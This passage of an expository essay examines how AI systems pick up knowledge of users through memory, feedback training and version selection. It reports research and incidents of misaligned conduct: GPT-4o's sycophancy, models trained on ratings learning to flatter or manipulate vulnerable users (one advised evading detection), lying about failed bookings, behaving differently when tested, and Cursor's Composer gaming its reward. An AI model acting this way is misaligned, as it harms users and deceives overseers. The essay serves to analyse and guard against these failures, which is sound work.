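Rules about content can do better, depending on how the operator writes them. A rule against sensitive notes requires someone or something to recognise every sensitive fact. OpenAI took this approach, and Dash and colleagues found health information in the notes of about a third of their participants. The opposite rule allows the solver to store only one kind of thing. For a mathematics solver, this could be finished theorems in a formal language. Software can check whether an entry is a theorem with a valid proof, so it would reject the note about La Rochelle without having to judge what is private.

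Such a store could be far larger than 1,000 bits and still reveal much less about the student, so a store's size is a poor guide to how much it reveals about people. For example, a million characters of theorems on continuous functions would help the solver with the student's next exercise without including her age or home town.

The rule still has gaps. The statement 12032004 + 1 = 12032005 is a theorem with a valid proof, and it contains the student's date of birth. An operator could close this gap by accepting only general statements in a standard form, like the designs in Drexler's catalogue. The choice of theorems also reveals information. If the solver files theorems by user, a student's list shows which course she is taking and where she got stuck, so they belong in one library without names or dates. A size cap also helps, because it limits how much information can get through an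 overlooked gap.

Users lose some convenience under this rule. The solver would not retain the student's preferences for short proofs and for writing open intervals as ]0, 1[. She could paste these preferences into each session, or the operator could offer a fixed form with a choice of two notation styles, eight languages, and short or long proofs. The form would allow 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 combinations, or 5 bits, and would have no field for personal details such as a twin or an illness. An unusual combination could still identify someone, for example if only one user chooses Finnish with French notation. The operator could drop a language that very few people choose, but those people would then have to use the solver in another one.

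Another option is to limit which chats can use the notes. Willison wanted memory that stayed within a single project, and OpenAI introduced this in August 2025 as *project-only memory*. Chats in such a project can refer to one another but not to chats outside it. This would have kept the pelicans out of his serious work. The setting doesn't restrict what the notes contain, so if someone discusses an illness in a project, ChatGPT can still build up a detailed record of it.

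Users can also remove personal details before sending a message. Dash and colleagues trained openly available models to do this. One rewrite turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", which asks for the same advice without saying who needs it. They report that more than 94% of the rewritten questions prevented ChatGPT-style notes from linking the sensitive information to the user. But the rewrites sometimes strayed from the original question. Their average similarity to the originals was between 0.38 and 0.59, depending on the model and method, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A mathematics question would probably suffer less, because removing the Friday deadline and the apology for bad English doesn't change the theorem.

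## Training on pooled user feedback: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's notes about a user affect only that user's chats, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its replies can affect everyone's, because OpenAI uses them to train new versions of its models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the release started.

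### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. The company takes a model already trained on a large amount of text, trains it on examples of good replies, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes replies to a prompt, the company's software scores them with several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

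The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

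OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the updated model uncritically praising virtually any idea and supporting delusions. OpenAI itself listed replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. Free users had it back by Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), and paying users were due to follow later that day.

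Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users' response over the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

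The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measured much the same thing that the new reward signal had trained the model to produce. Kumar and Garrabrant had described this weakness in audits six years earlier. The only warning came from the expert testers, who judged the model by a different standard, their own sense of how an assistant should behave.

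In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison found it "relatively thin" and compared the longer explanation of 2 May to a good engineering report on a service failure. The ratings are a likely cause of the flattery, but neither explanation measures how much each change contributed, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large a part the ratings played.

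OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer an optional trial phase for users who want to give early feedback, give hands-on testing more weight, and give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training. This last change could well reduce flattery, but the reward signals would have to capture more about people, because it is harder to predict whether someone will be glad of a reply next month than whether they will press a feedback button now.

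### How ratings become knowledge of people

A rating carries at most one bit of information, and if nine ratings in ten are positive, the average rating carries about 0.47 bits. Each rating also reflects the rater's mood, the topic and whether the answer was right, so one rating shows almost nothing about what people in general prefer.

Pooling feedback makes small preferences detectable. Suppose the mathematics solver's users approve of 81% of proofs written in a confident tone and 80% of equally good proofs written in a cautious one. With 100 ratings of each kind, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by 5.6 percentage points, which hides the real difference of one point. With a million ratings of each kind, chance typically moves it by about 0.056 points, and the real difference is about 18 times as large. The preference can then show up clearly in the pooled data even if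 no individual user is aware of it.

OpenAI has not explained in detail how it turned ratings into a reward. Meta has, for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reads a conversation and a reply and estimates the probability *u* that the user will give a thumbs-up. Its training penalty is −log *u* if the user gives one and −log(1 − *u*) if not. Each example changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. Over many examples, changes that reflect shared tastes add up, while those that reflect one person's quirks largely cancel out.

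The developer can then train the chat model to score well with this network. Many methods also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In a simple version with two kinds of reply, flattering and frank, the best balance between reward and penalty is

odds of flattery after training = odds before × *e*^(*d*/*β*),

where *d* is the extra reward for flattery and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 20% of replies were flattering before training, which is odds of 0.25, and that the primary reward disapproves of flattery enough to make *d*/*β* equal to −4. Training then reduces the share of flattering replies to about 0.5%.

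Now suppose the developer makes three changes, each of which adds 1.5 to *d*/*β*. With only one of them, the share is 2%, which a tester might never notice. With all three, *d*/*β* is +0.5 and the share is 29%. The numbers are invented, and real changes might not add up so neatly, but this is one way changes that look harmless separately could produce the result OpenAI described.

The new weights then serve every user, and at the time about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even someone who had never rated a reply would have used a model shaped by those who had. Removing names doesn't prevent this influence. Meta's developers filter out identifying information before training on conversations, and their networks still learned to predict what users reward.

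Some of what a model learns from ratings reflects when users tend to give them. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it later for the final answer, so a network trained on ratings favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to approve at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the network learns to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues connect this bias with the GPT-4o update. A solver trained in the same way might stop asking students which definition of continuity their course uses and write a long proof instead.

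For these reasons, Meta's developers decided against using predicted ratings directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Their main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators, and they used the predicted ratings only to help choose which candidate replies the next version would learn from. Ratings therefore still influenced the weights, but less strongly.

### Singling out users who can be manipulated

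A general taste for praise leads a model to flatter everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown, about six months before the GPT-4o update, that training on feedback can also produce a model that treats users differently. They used simulated users and repeated the following cycle:

1. A language model received the opening of a conversation from a collection of about 128,000, which another model had written. The model in training was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.
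2. A further model played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. In some settings, it also continued the conversation.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The new version then generated the next round of conversations.

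In the first experiments, every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The model learned a different tactic in each setting within a few rounds.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | to encourage the habit |
| Booking assistant | a ticket, although the booking tool always failed | to claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
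| Advice on a decision | help in deciding whether to try something risky | to leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | an opinion on a disputed issue | to agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In one example, the trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medicine from her workplace was a clever plan, and advised her on how to avoid detection.

Not everyone rewards such replies, so the researchers then made most users in the therapy setting approve of good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave properly with the rest.

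Suppose a harmful reply scores one unit higher than a proper one with a gameable user and one unit lower with anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, sending it to everyone lowers the average score by 0.96 units. Sending it raises the expected score only when the clues in the conversation make the user more likely than not to be gameable. The odds start at 1 to 49, so those clues must raise them more than 49-fold, which takes log₂ 49 ≈ 5.6 bits of information. Picking out one of the solver's 4,000 users takes about 12 bits, so a system could know enough to manipulate someone without being able to identify them.

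The 5.6 bits can come from stored state or from the conversation. In the main experiment, they came from a short profile that the model received with the user's message, as ChatGPT receives its notes. The profile described gameable users as gullible, for example, and others as independent. Williams and colleagues then changed the clues in a further set of trials, with half of the users gameable:

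- **No profile, clear clues in the message:** the model learned to target gameable users faster than it had with the profile.
- **No profile, faint clues:** the model struggled to tell users apart when it could reply only once, but had no trouble in conversations with two turns.
- **Identical opening messages:** the model could judge users only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.
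- **A profile that differed only in favourite colour:** the gameable users preferred red and the others blue, and the model learned to use the colour.

Training across many users puts a tactic into the model's weights, along with the signs that it will succeed. The model then finds those signs in a new user's messages, or in her profile if she has one. This works even if she has never used the model before and nobody has recorded anything about her.

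The model has less opportunity to do this with paid annotators, the researchers point out, because it usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply. It can learn only tactics that work on annotators on average. A user who rates her own conversation has already given the model clues about herself.

### Attempts to remove the behaviour

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which GPT-4o-mini was less able to recognise as harmful.

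The harmful models often scored almost the same as the original model on standard public tests, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language. For the model trained with 2% gameable users, the difference disappeared. The test questions contained none of the signs that triggered the harmful behaviour. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

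Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that some settings were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. User approval was the only reward in the main experiments, while OpenAI combined ratings with several other signals. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights, but these are small by current standards. The experiments show that targeting can emerge from ordinary feedback training, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

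### Evidence from real ratings

A later paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), examines users' thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It identifies conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning roughly that they could leave a user less able to form her own judgements or make her own decisions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training on these ratings would therefore reward such conversations.

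This case is the closest match to the simulated users, but it doesn't show that people preferred the harmful part. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. A person in distress may have given a thumbs-up because she felt heard.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9% of the user discussions it covers, including worries that constant validation leads people to cut off friends. Other users valued the validation, and some compared it to methods used in psychotherapy. Pooled ratings average these opposing preferences, and that average shapes the replies both groups receive.

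Some ratings are dishonest. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a few hundred ratings from a single user could change the answers small language models gave all users, in both facts and style. A formal limit on each person's influence would reduce this danger, but the model would still learn tastes that millions of people share.

An alternative to pooling feedback is to learn each user's preferences separately. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this, and after the April episode OpenAI also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality. Giving frank answers to users who want them is better than giving everyone the same default. But the paper concedes that a model that understands a person's biases and weak points could use them to manipulate that person. Learning preferences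 separately would directly give the model the information that Williams and colleagues' models had to infer.

### Benefits of feedback and the speed of the rollback

Training on feedback has benefits. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Nie and colleagues give an example from Meta, whose chatbot often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The developers collected such failures from real conversations, trained on corrected examples and cut the failure rate on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5%. The share of harmless requests that the chatbot refused also fell, from more than 20% to less than 5% in tests based on users' conversations.

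Meta's other results are harder to count as benefits. Seven of the eight versions it released to the public increased chatbot use, by up to 19.4% on one measure. People may use a chatbot more because it is better company or because it has learned to hold their attention, and the measure does not distinguish between these reasons. Training on the newest conversations also worked better than training on older ones, by 10.6% on the same measure, so a company that wants such gains has a reason to keep collecting conversations.

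Optimizing more strongly for users' signals eventually failed even by Meta's own standard, use per active person, which fell by 2.9% with the twelfth version. A network trained on user conversations had rated that version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The developers concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit errors in the first network, and they now treat a figure above 65% as a warning.

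Defenders of feedback training can also point to the speed of the rollback. OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of completing the release, which is reassuring in the case of flattery. The flattery was easy to notice because the model flattered nearly everyone and people compared their experiences in public.

Targeted manipulation would be harder to find. Suppose one conversation in 50 resembles the therapy setting and 2% of those users are gameable. The harmful replies would then appear in one conversation in 2,500. A reviewer would have to read about 7,500 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and would still have to recognise it. The affected users would be unlikely to complain, since they gave the thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's replies to the kinds of messages it trained on. Only the developer can do this,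 because no one else has those messages.

### Resets and bans after an update

Resetting ChatGPT before every chat would not have protected its users in April 2025, because each chat would still have started from the new weights. The emergency edit on Sunday night changed only the system prompt, so the tendency to flatter stayed in the weights until the rollback replaced them. Even the rollback probably did not remove everything that users' ratings had taught the model. In its first explanation, OpenAI described such ratings as part of how it normally shapes its models, so the restored version may have learned from earlier ratings.

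A memory limit would have helped at most a little. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the simulations, removing the profile didn't stop the targeting, because the conversation contained the clues. Even a one-bit memory could have held the favourite colour that the model learned to use.

Of the three measures, only a training ban would have kept the new ratings out of GPT-4o's weights. It would not have affected the paid annotators, whose preferences also teach a model what people like to read. It might also have allowed training on simulated users. Williams and colleagues used no deployment data, but their models still learned to recognise and exploit vulnerable people, because the models that played the users had learned from human writing how such people respond. To keep this knowledge out of a model,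 a ban would have to cover every reward that depends on human approval, including the approval of simulated users.

That would be a serious loss for a general assistant, which needs to know when it has answered in the wrong language. A mathematics solver would lose less, because its developers could reward it only when software accepts a formal proof. But the French student would still want an explanation in ordinary prose, and the developers would have no ratings showing which explanations students could follow. They could ask her to mark the line where she got lost, read the answers themselves and correct the explanations by hand. This would take longer than retraining, which a company with a code-completion tool can repeat within hours, and the developers' corrections would still give the solver some knowledge of its readers.

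## Choosing between model versions: an experiment with simulated users and a code-completion tool

Knowledge of people can also enter a model when a company keeps whichever version its users like best, even if the company doesn't train on their data. Audits can have a similar effect. Kumar and Garrabrant warn in *Thoughts on Human Models* that engineers who reject and debug one flawed version after another end up selecting versions whose flaws they miss, even if no version remembers anything.

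Suppose an audit finds that the mathematics solver skips steps in long proofs, and the engineers try changes until they no longer see the fault. To use invented figures, each change has a 50% chance of removing the fault, a 10% chance of hiding it from the auditors and a 40% chance of leaving it in plain view. The chance that the fault remains when the engineers stop is then 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 17%. After 30 faults, about five remain hidden from the auditors. This can happen even if the solver has no knowledge of the auditors.

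Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models human approval, because the inner pressure acts more often. Such a system could check thousands of designs against its model of the auditors before showing them one, while engineers reject a version only when an audit finds a problem.

This is less reassuring if the outer loop runs quickly and has many versions to choose from, a case that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news site's software can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its readers better, or by changing the readership until it is easier to predict. An incentive is "hidden" if the software learns as though the incentive weren't there.

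### Yesterday's action and today's reward

The main test is a small game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which the learner plays against its own previous move. At each step, it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that move and the previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

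On any step, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating, but it lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A player maximizing long-run reward would therefore cooperate every time and average 0, while constant defection averages −½.

The researchers wanted their learners to defect, because defection was the sign that a learner was maximizing only its present reward. Such a learner has no reason to change the world for its own later benefit. Each learner consisted of one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. It received no input, so it couldn't see its previous move. The training method adjusted the number only to increase the present reward, and without an outer loop the learners almost never settled on cooperation.

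Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, a method introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017):

1. Many learners train side by side for a fixed number of steps, the *interval*.
2. The outer loop scores each learner, here by its reward on the last step of the interval.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both their weights and their training settings, such as how large a change each step makes.
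4. It alters the settings at random, and the next interval begins.

With this outer loop, learners in large populations often cooperated more than they defected, even though the reward had not changed and training within each interval still optimized only for the present step.

The reason is easiest to see for a learner that cooperates with a steady probability *p*. Its previous move was cooperative with probability *p*, which adds *p* to its average reward, and cooperating now costs it *p*/2. With the fixed −½, its average reward is

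*p* − *p*/2 − ½ = (*p* − 1)/2.

This rises with *p*, so the outer loop tends to copy learners that cooperate. Ordinary training discourages cooperation because it includes only the penalty of *p*/2. Shorter intervals made cooperation more common because they let the outer loop act more often between periods of ordinary training.

Larger populations also helped because they contain more unusual learners. Given how the researchers drew the starting numbers, about 1.4% of learners begin by cooperating at least 90% of the time. A group of 10 usually has none, while a group of 1,000 has about 14. A few successful ones are enough, because the outer loop spreads them.

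Cooperation appeared even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop compared learners on a single reward. Krueger and colleagues explain that a learner's actions are correlated over time, so one that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is already receiving the benefit. In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0 each. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step the copy earns ½, but the original earns −½ because its last move was to defect, and the outer loop overwrites it. Soon every defector's reward is reduced by its earlier defection, and copies of the remaining cooperators replace the defectors.

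Two further experiments support this account. With a different outer loop, which raised the total reward over the last few steps, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. The researchers also tried Q-learning without an outer loop. This method, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs because its estimates mixed up the effects of the present move and the previous one. This happened only with specially chosen starting conditions, but it shows that an outer loop is not the only way to reveal a hidden incentive.

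The researchers found the same pattern in a test without moves or opponents. A learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. If it guessed above 0.5 for the second, the first would be zero next time and easy to predict. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but reduces a later one. Learners trained in the ordinary way settled on predicting zero for both, as intended, but learners in large populations with an outer loop often guessed above 0.5 for the second number.

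### Simulated readers

The game involves no people, so Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of a news site. It had 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. At each step, one reader arrived, the software chose an article for the top of the page, and the reader clicked on something according to his interests. Two rules then changed the readership:

- Readers of that type became more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the top article interested them.
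- Their interest in the topic of that article grew, whatever it was. The researchers based this on evidence that people find a claim more believable after seeing it before.

Twenty copies of the software trained in parallel, each with its own readers, and their only goal was to predict clicks. Every 10 steps, the outer loop replaced the weights of the less accurate copies with those of the more accurate ones. It did not change the training settings in this experiment.

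Over 20 trials, the outer loop made the software accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically remained. Only copies with more than 60% accuracy caused the extra drift, while less accurate copies caused less drift with an outer loop than without one. A weak predictor may be unable to gain anything from shaping its audience.

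Selection increased the drift, even though each copy trained only to predict the next click. This increase is more informative than the drift itself, because the simulation's rules guaranteed some drift under any recommender. The researchers call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality, and the result held only when the types of reader started out about equally common and the readership changed faster than individual interests did.

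### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. With 100 learners, for example, there are 100 copies of the game, and each learner moves to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of the learner that takes its place, not its own.

Let *q* be the average rate of cooperation among the other learners. The average reward becomes

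*q* − *p*/2 − ½,

so cooperating only costs a learner, and the outer loop has no reason to copy cooperators. In the game, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, and it fixed all the Q-learning failures. The exception was a group of 10 learners with one-step intervals, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. A likely reason is that in a small group, many learners are copies of one another, so the benefit often goes to a near relative.

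The remedy did not work on the simulated news site. It left the drift caused by the outer loop about the same, and without an outer loop it mainly made learning harder. It assumes that the copies of the environment stay similar, but each readership changed in its own way, so the best article for one was not the best for another. Real groups of users differ in the same way, so the failure on the news site is a better guide to products than the success in the game.

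*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of outer loop to eight copies of a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, each trained on four processors for 66 hours. Copies that could inherit one another's weights and settings did better than copies that started from the same settings and trained separately. These comparisons measured performance, not whether the models learned to influence anyone. Williams and colleagues cite the 2020 tests, but their models learned to manipulate simulated users directly from ratings, with no selection between versions.

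### Retraining on accepted code

The company behind the code editor Cursor runs an outer loop several times a day. The editor's *Tab* feature suggests what a programmer might type next, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain and two colleagues, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The company gives a new version to users, records which suggestions they accept and trains the next version on the results. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests arrive. Jain and colleagues say that most other developers of language models release a new version only every few months.

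In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

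The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, they accepted about the same number as before. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old version, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, so the gain is mainly about 21 fewer useless interruptions.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar procedure for *Composer*, the company's model for carrying out whole programming tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each round collects billions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models process, and a new version can be ready in about five hours. The company checks each version against a set of standard tests before release. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the code it wrote stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer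 dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, and the company measured them itself and gave no margins of error.

Training on real use is meant to teach Composer about people. It had already trained in simulated programming environments, but Jackson and colleagues say the user was the hardest part to simulate: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

Of the two conditions that favoured cooperation in the game, only the short interval clearly applies to Cursor, whose versions do not compete in a group of 1,000. But the formula behind Tab's training contains an assumption like the one the game exposed. It averages over the situations in which the model makes suggestions as if the mix of situations were fixed. Accepted suggestions become part of the code, however, so the model affects the situations in which later suggestions are made. If a version nudged programmers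 into a more uniform style, their code would be easier to predict a week later.

Training on single suggestions does not reward the model for this, but an A/B test that kept the same programmers on the same version for a week would. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes a comparable open-source system, recommends releasing a new version only if it has a higher acceptance rate than the old one in an A/B test. Randomly assigning each programmer a version every day would work like context swapping and spread the benefit over all versions. Cursor has not reported any such effect on programmers' style, and people might accept a uniform style simply because it is better.

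### How Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer found a way to score well without doing the work. Composer reads files and runs programs by sending requests called tool calls, which must be correctly formed. The developers originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by sending invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

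Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits to a user's code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. The share of replies with edits fell sharply, and the developers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely in this kind of training but harder to get away with. Real users complain when the tool doesn't do its job, so each trick works like a bug report. This argument is reasonable for tricks that make the tool less useful in ways that users report or a chart shows. The developers noticed the questions because the editing rate fell, but they would have missed a trick that left every measurement looking normal. Kumar and Garrabrant's point about audits applies here, since the developers can repair only the tricks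 they notice, and the rest stay in place.

Testing before release may not catch the rest. In the transcript of Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is simulated or real, and that it behaves differently during training than in the product. If so, a test in a simulated environment is weak evidence of how the same version will treat a programmer.

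### What the tool learns about programmers

Tab deals only with code, but a programmer decides whether to accept each suggestion. Jain and colleagues presume that the model develops an internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, or at least of whether it exceeds 25%. Such an estimate is almost exactly Kumar and Garrabrant's simplest example of a human model, a component that predicts whether people will say yes or no.

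Acceptance also differs from correctness. Suppose programmers accept a correct five-line suggestion 50% of the time, because it takes effort to read, and a two-line suggestion with a rare bug 60% of the time, because it looks obviously right. In the simplified reward, the correct suggestion earns 0.25 on average and the faulty one 0.35. Over millions of requests, this would teach the model which errors programmers overlook. Composer's reward is better because it depends on whether code stays in the project, but undetected bugs stay there as well.

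This method mainly adds knowledge of people in general to the weights. The method that Jain and colleagues describe doesn't give each programmer separate weights, and one person's choices have little effect among 400 million requests a day. The model's knowledge of an individual programmer comes from the input, which includes the code she is working on. GitHub's Copilot, an older tool, made some use of this kind of knowledge. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot used a small formula with 11 inputs to determine whether to show a suggestion. One input was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

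The distinction may become less clear. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, using data from the people who work there. For a company with 10,000 programmers, this would still be knowledge of a group. For a company with three, the weights would encode the habits of three identifiable people, and a reset before each session would not erase that information.

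Users have some control over whether companies train on their choices. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on a user's prompts, code and editor actions if the user has turned off Privacy Mode. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows training on individual users' interactions with Copilot unless they opt out, but excludes accounts that an organisation provides. As with ChatGPT's ratings, a programmer who keeps her data out of training still uses a model shaped by other people's choices.

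Restricting the tool to code doesn't keep this knowledge within programming either, because it can contribute to a general-purpose model that the same company trains. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) presented the general-purpose model Grok 4.6 as an early result of their work together. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that Cursor has been involved in training the Grok models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, had already announced that the two companies would use their "combined data" to train a much larger model. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX introduced an assistant called Grok Bot.

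### Measures that reach the outer loop

A reset returns each episode to the saved copy, and the outer loop decides which copy that is. A reset would have changed nothing for the learners in the 2020 game, because they had no input and no stored state. Their tendency to cooperate lay entirely in one number in the weights. A short-term goal doesn't rule out longer-term habits either. BoMAI, the boxed agent whose goal ends with each episode, could acquire them if its engineers ran many copies and kept those with the best results over a hundred episodes.

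Fixing the selection criteria in advance does help. The solver's developers could decide to keep whichever version proves the most theorems from a sealed list, and never look at how often students return. The reactions of the 4,000 users would then have no influence on the choice. But strictly fixed criteria would have stopped Cursor's developers from correcting the rule on broken tool calls. A workable compromise is to allow corrections but set aside some tests that nobody uses to choose or repair a version. Once the developers start fixing failures on those tests, they need new ones.

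Another measure is to have fewer rounds. If developers build their candidates without any user data and choose one of *K* candidates in each of *R* rounds, the choices convey at most

*R* × log₂ *K* bits.

With five candidates, this is about 9 bits a year for quarterly releases and about 4,000 for a release every five hours. Cursor's rounds can convey far more, because each one also trains on what users did. Even so, the limit is weak protection, because a single round is enough to select a candidate that happens to flatter people if the developers choose by popularity.

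Jackson and colleagues have a good reason for frequent rounds, because their training works best on data from the current version, and they see a greater risk with older data of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A solver that doesn't train on user data avoids this problem, so with less frequent rounds its developers would mostly lose the chance to correct mistakes quickly.

The last measure is to base the reward on automated checks. For Composer 2.5, Cursor took working programs with many tests, had an agent delete a feature and rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the tests passed. This reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but the model still found ways around the task. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's description from a leftover temporary file. In another, it decompiled a finished program to reconstruct the missing part. Cursor found both with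 automated monitoring. Such tricks are a nuisance, but they exploit leftover files rather than a reader's inattention, so the model learns nothing about people from them.

A proof checker leaves less room for such tricks, but it can't check whether an explanation is clear. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5's communication style, which the company says existing benchmarks don't capture well. The reward is only part of the outer loop, so the solver's developers would still have to avoid choosing between versions by popularity.

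## Bans on training with user data, deletion orders and privacy budgets

Of the three measures, only a training ban keeps users' messages out of the next version's weights. Companies, courts and regulators already have rules about user data, but few are complete bans. The effect of these rules depends on which uses of the data count as training and on what happens to models already trained on it.

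### Anthropic's consumer terms

Until 2025, Anthropic trained Claude on consumers' conversations only if they had turned on a setting that allowed it. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which Anthropic published on 28 August, asked everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether the company could train on their chats and coding sessions. The choice covered new chats and old ones that a user resumed. After 8 October, existing users could not continue using Claude without choosing. The change did not apply to business, government and education plans or to the API.

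Anthropic presented training on user chats as a choice for users, but the pop-up favoured agreeing to it. According to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, it had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

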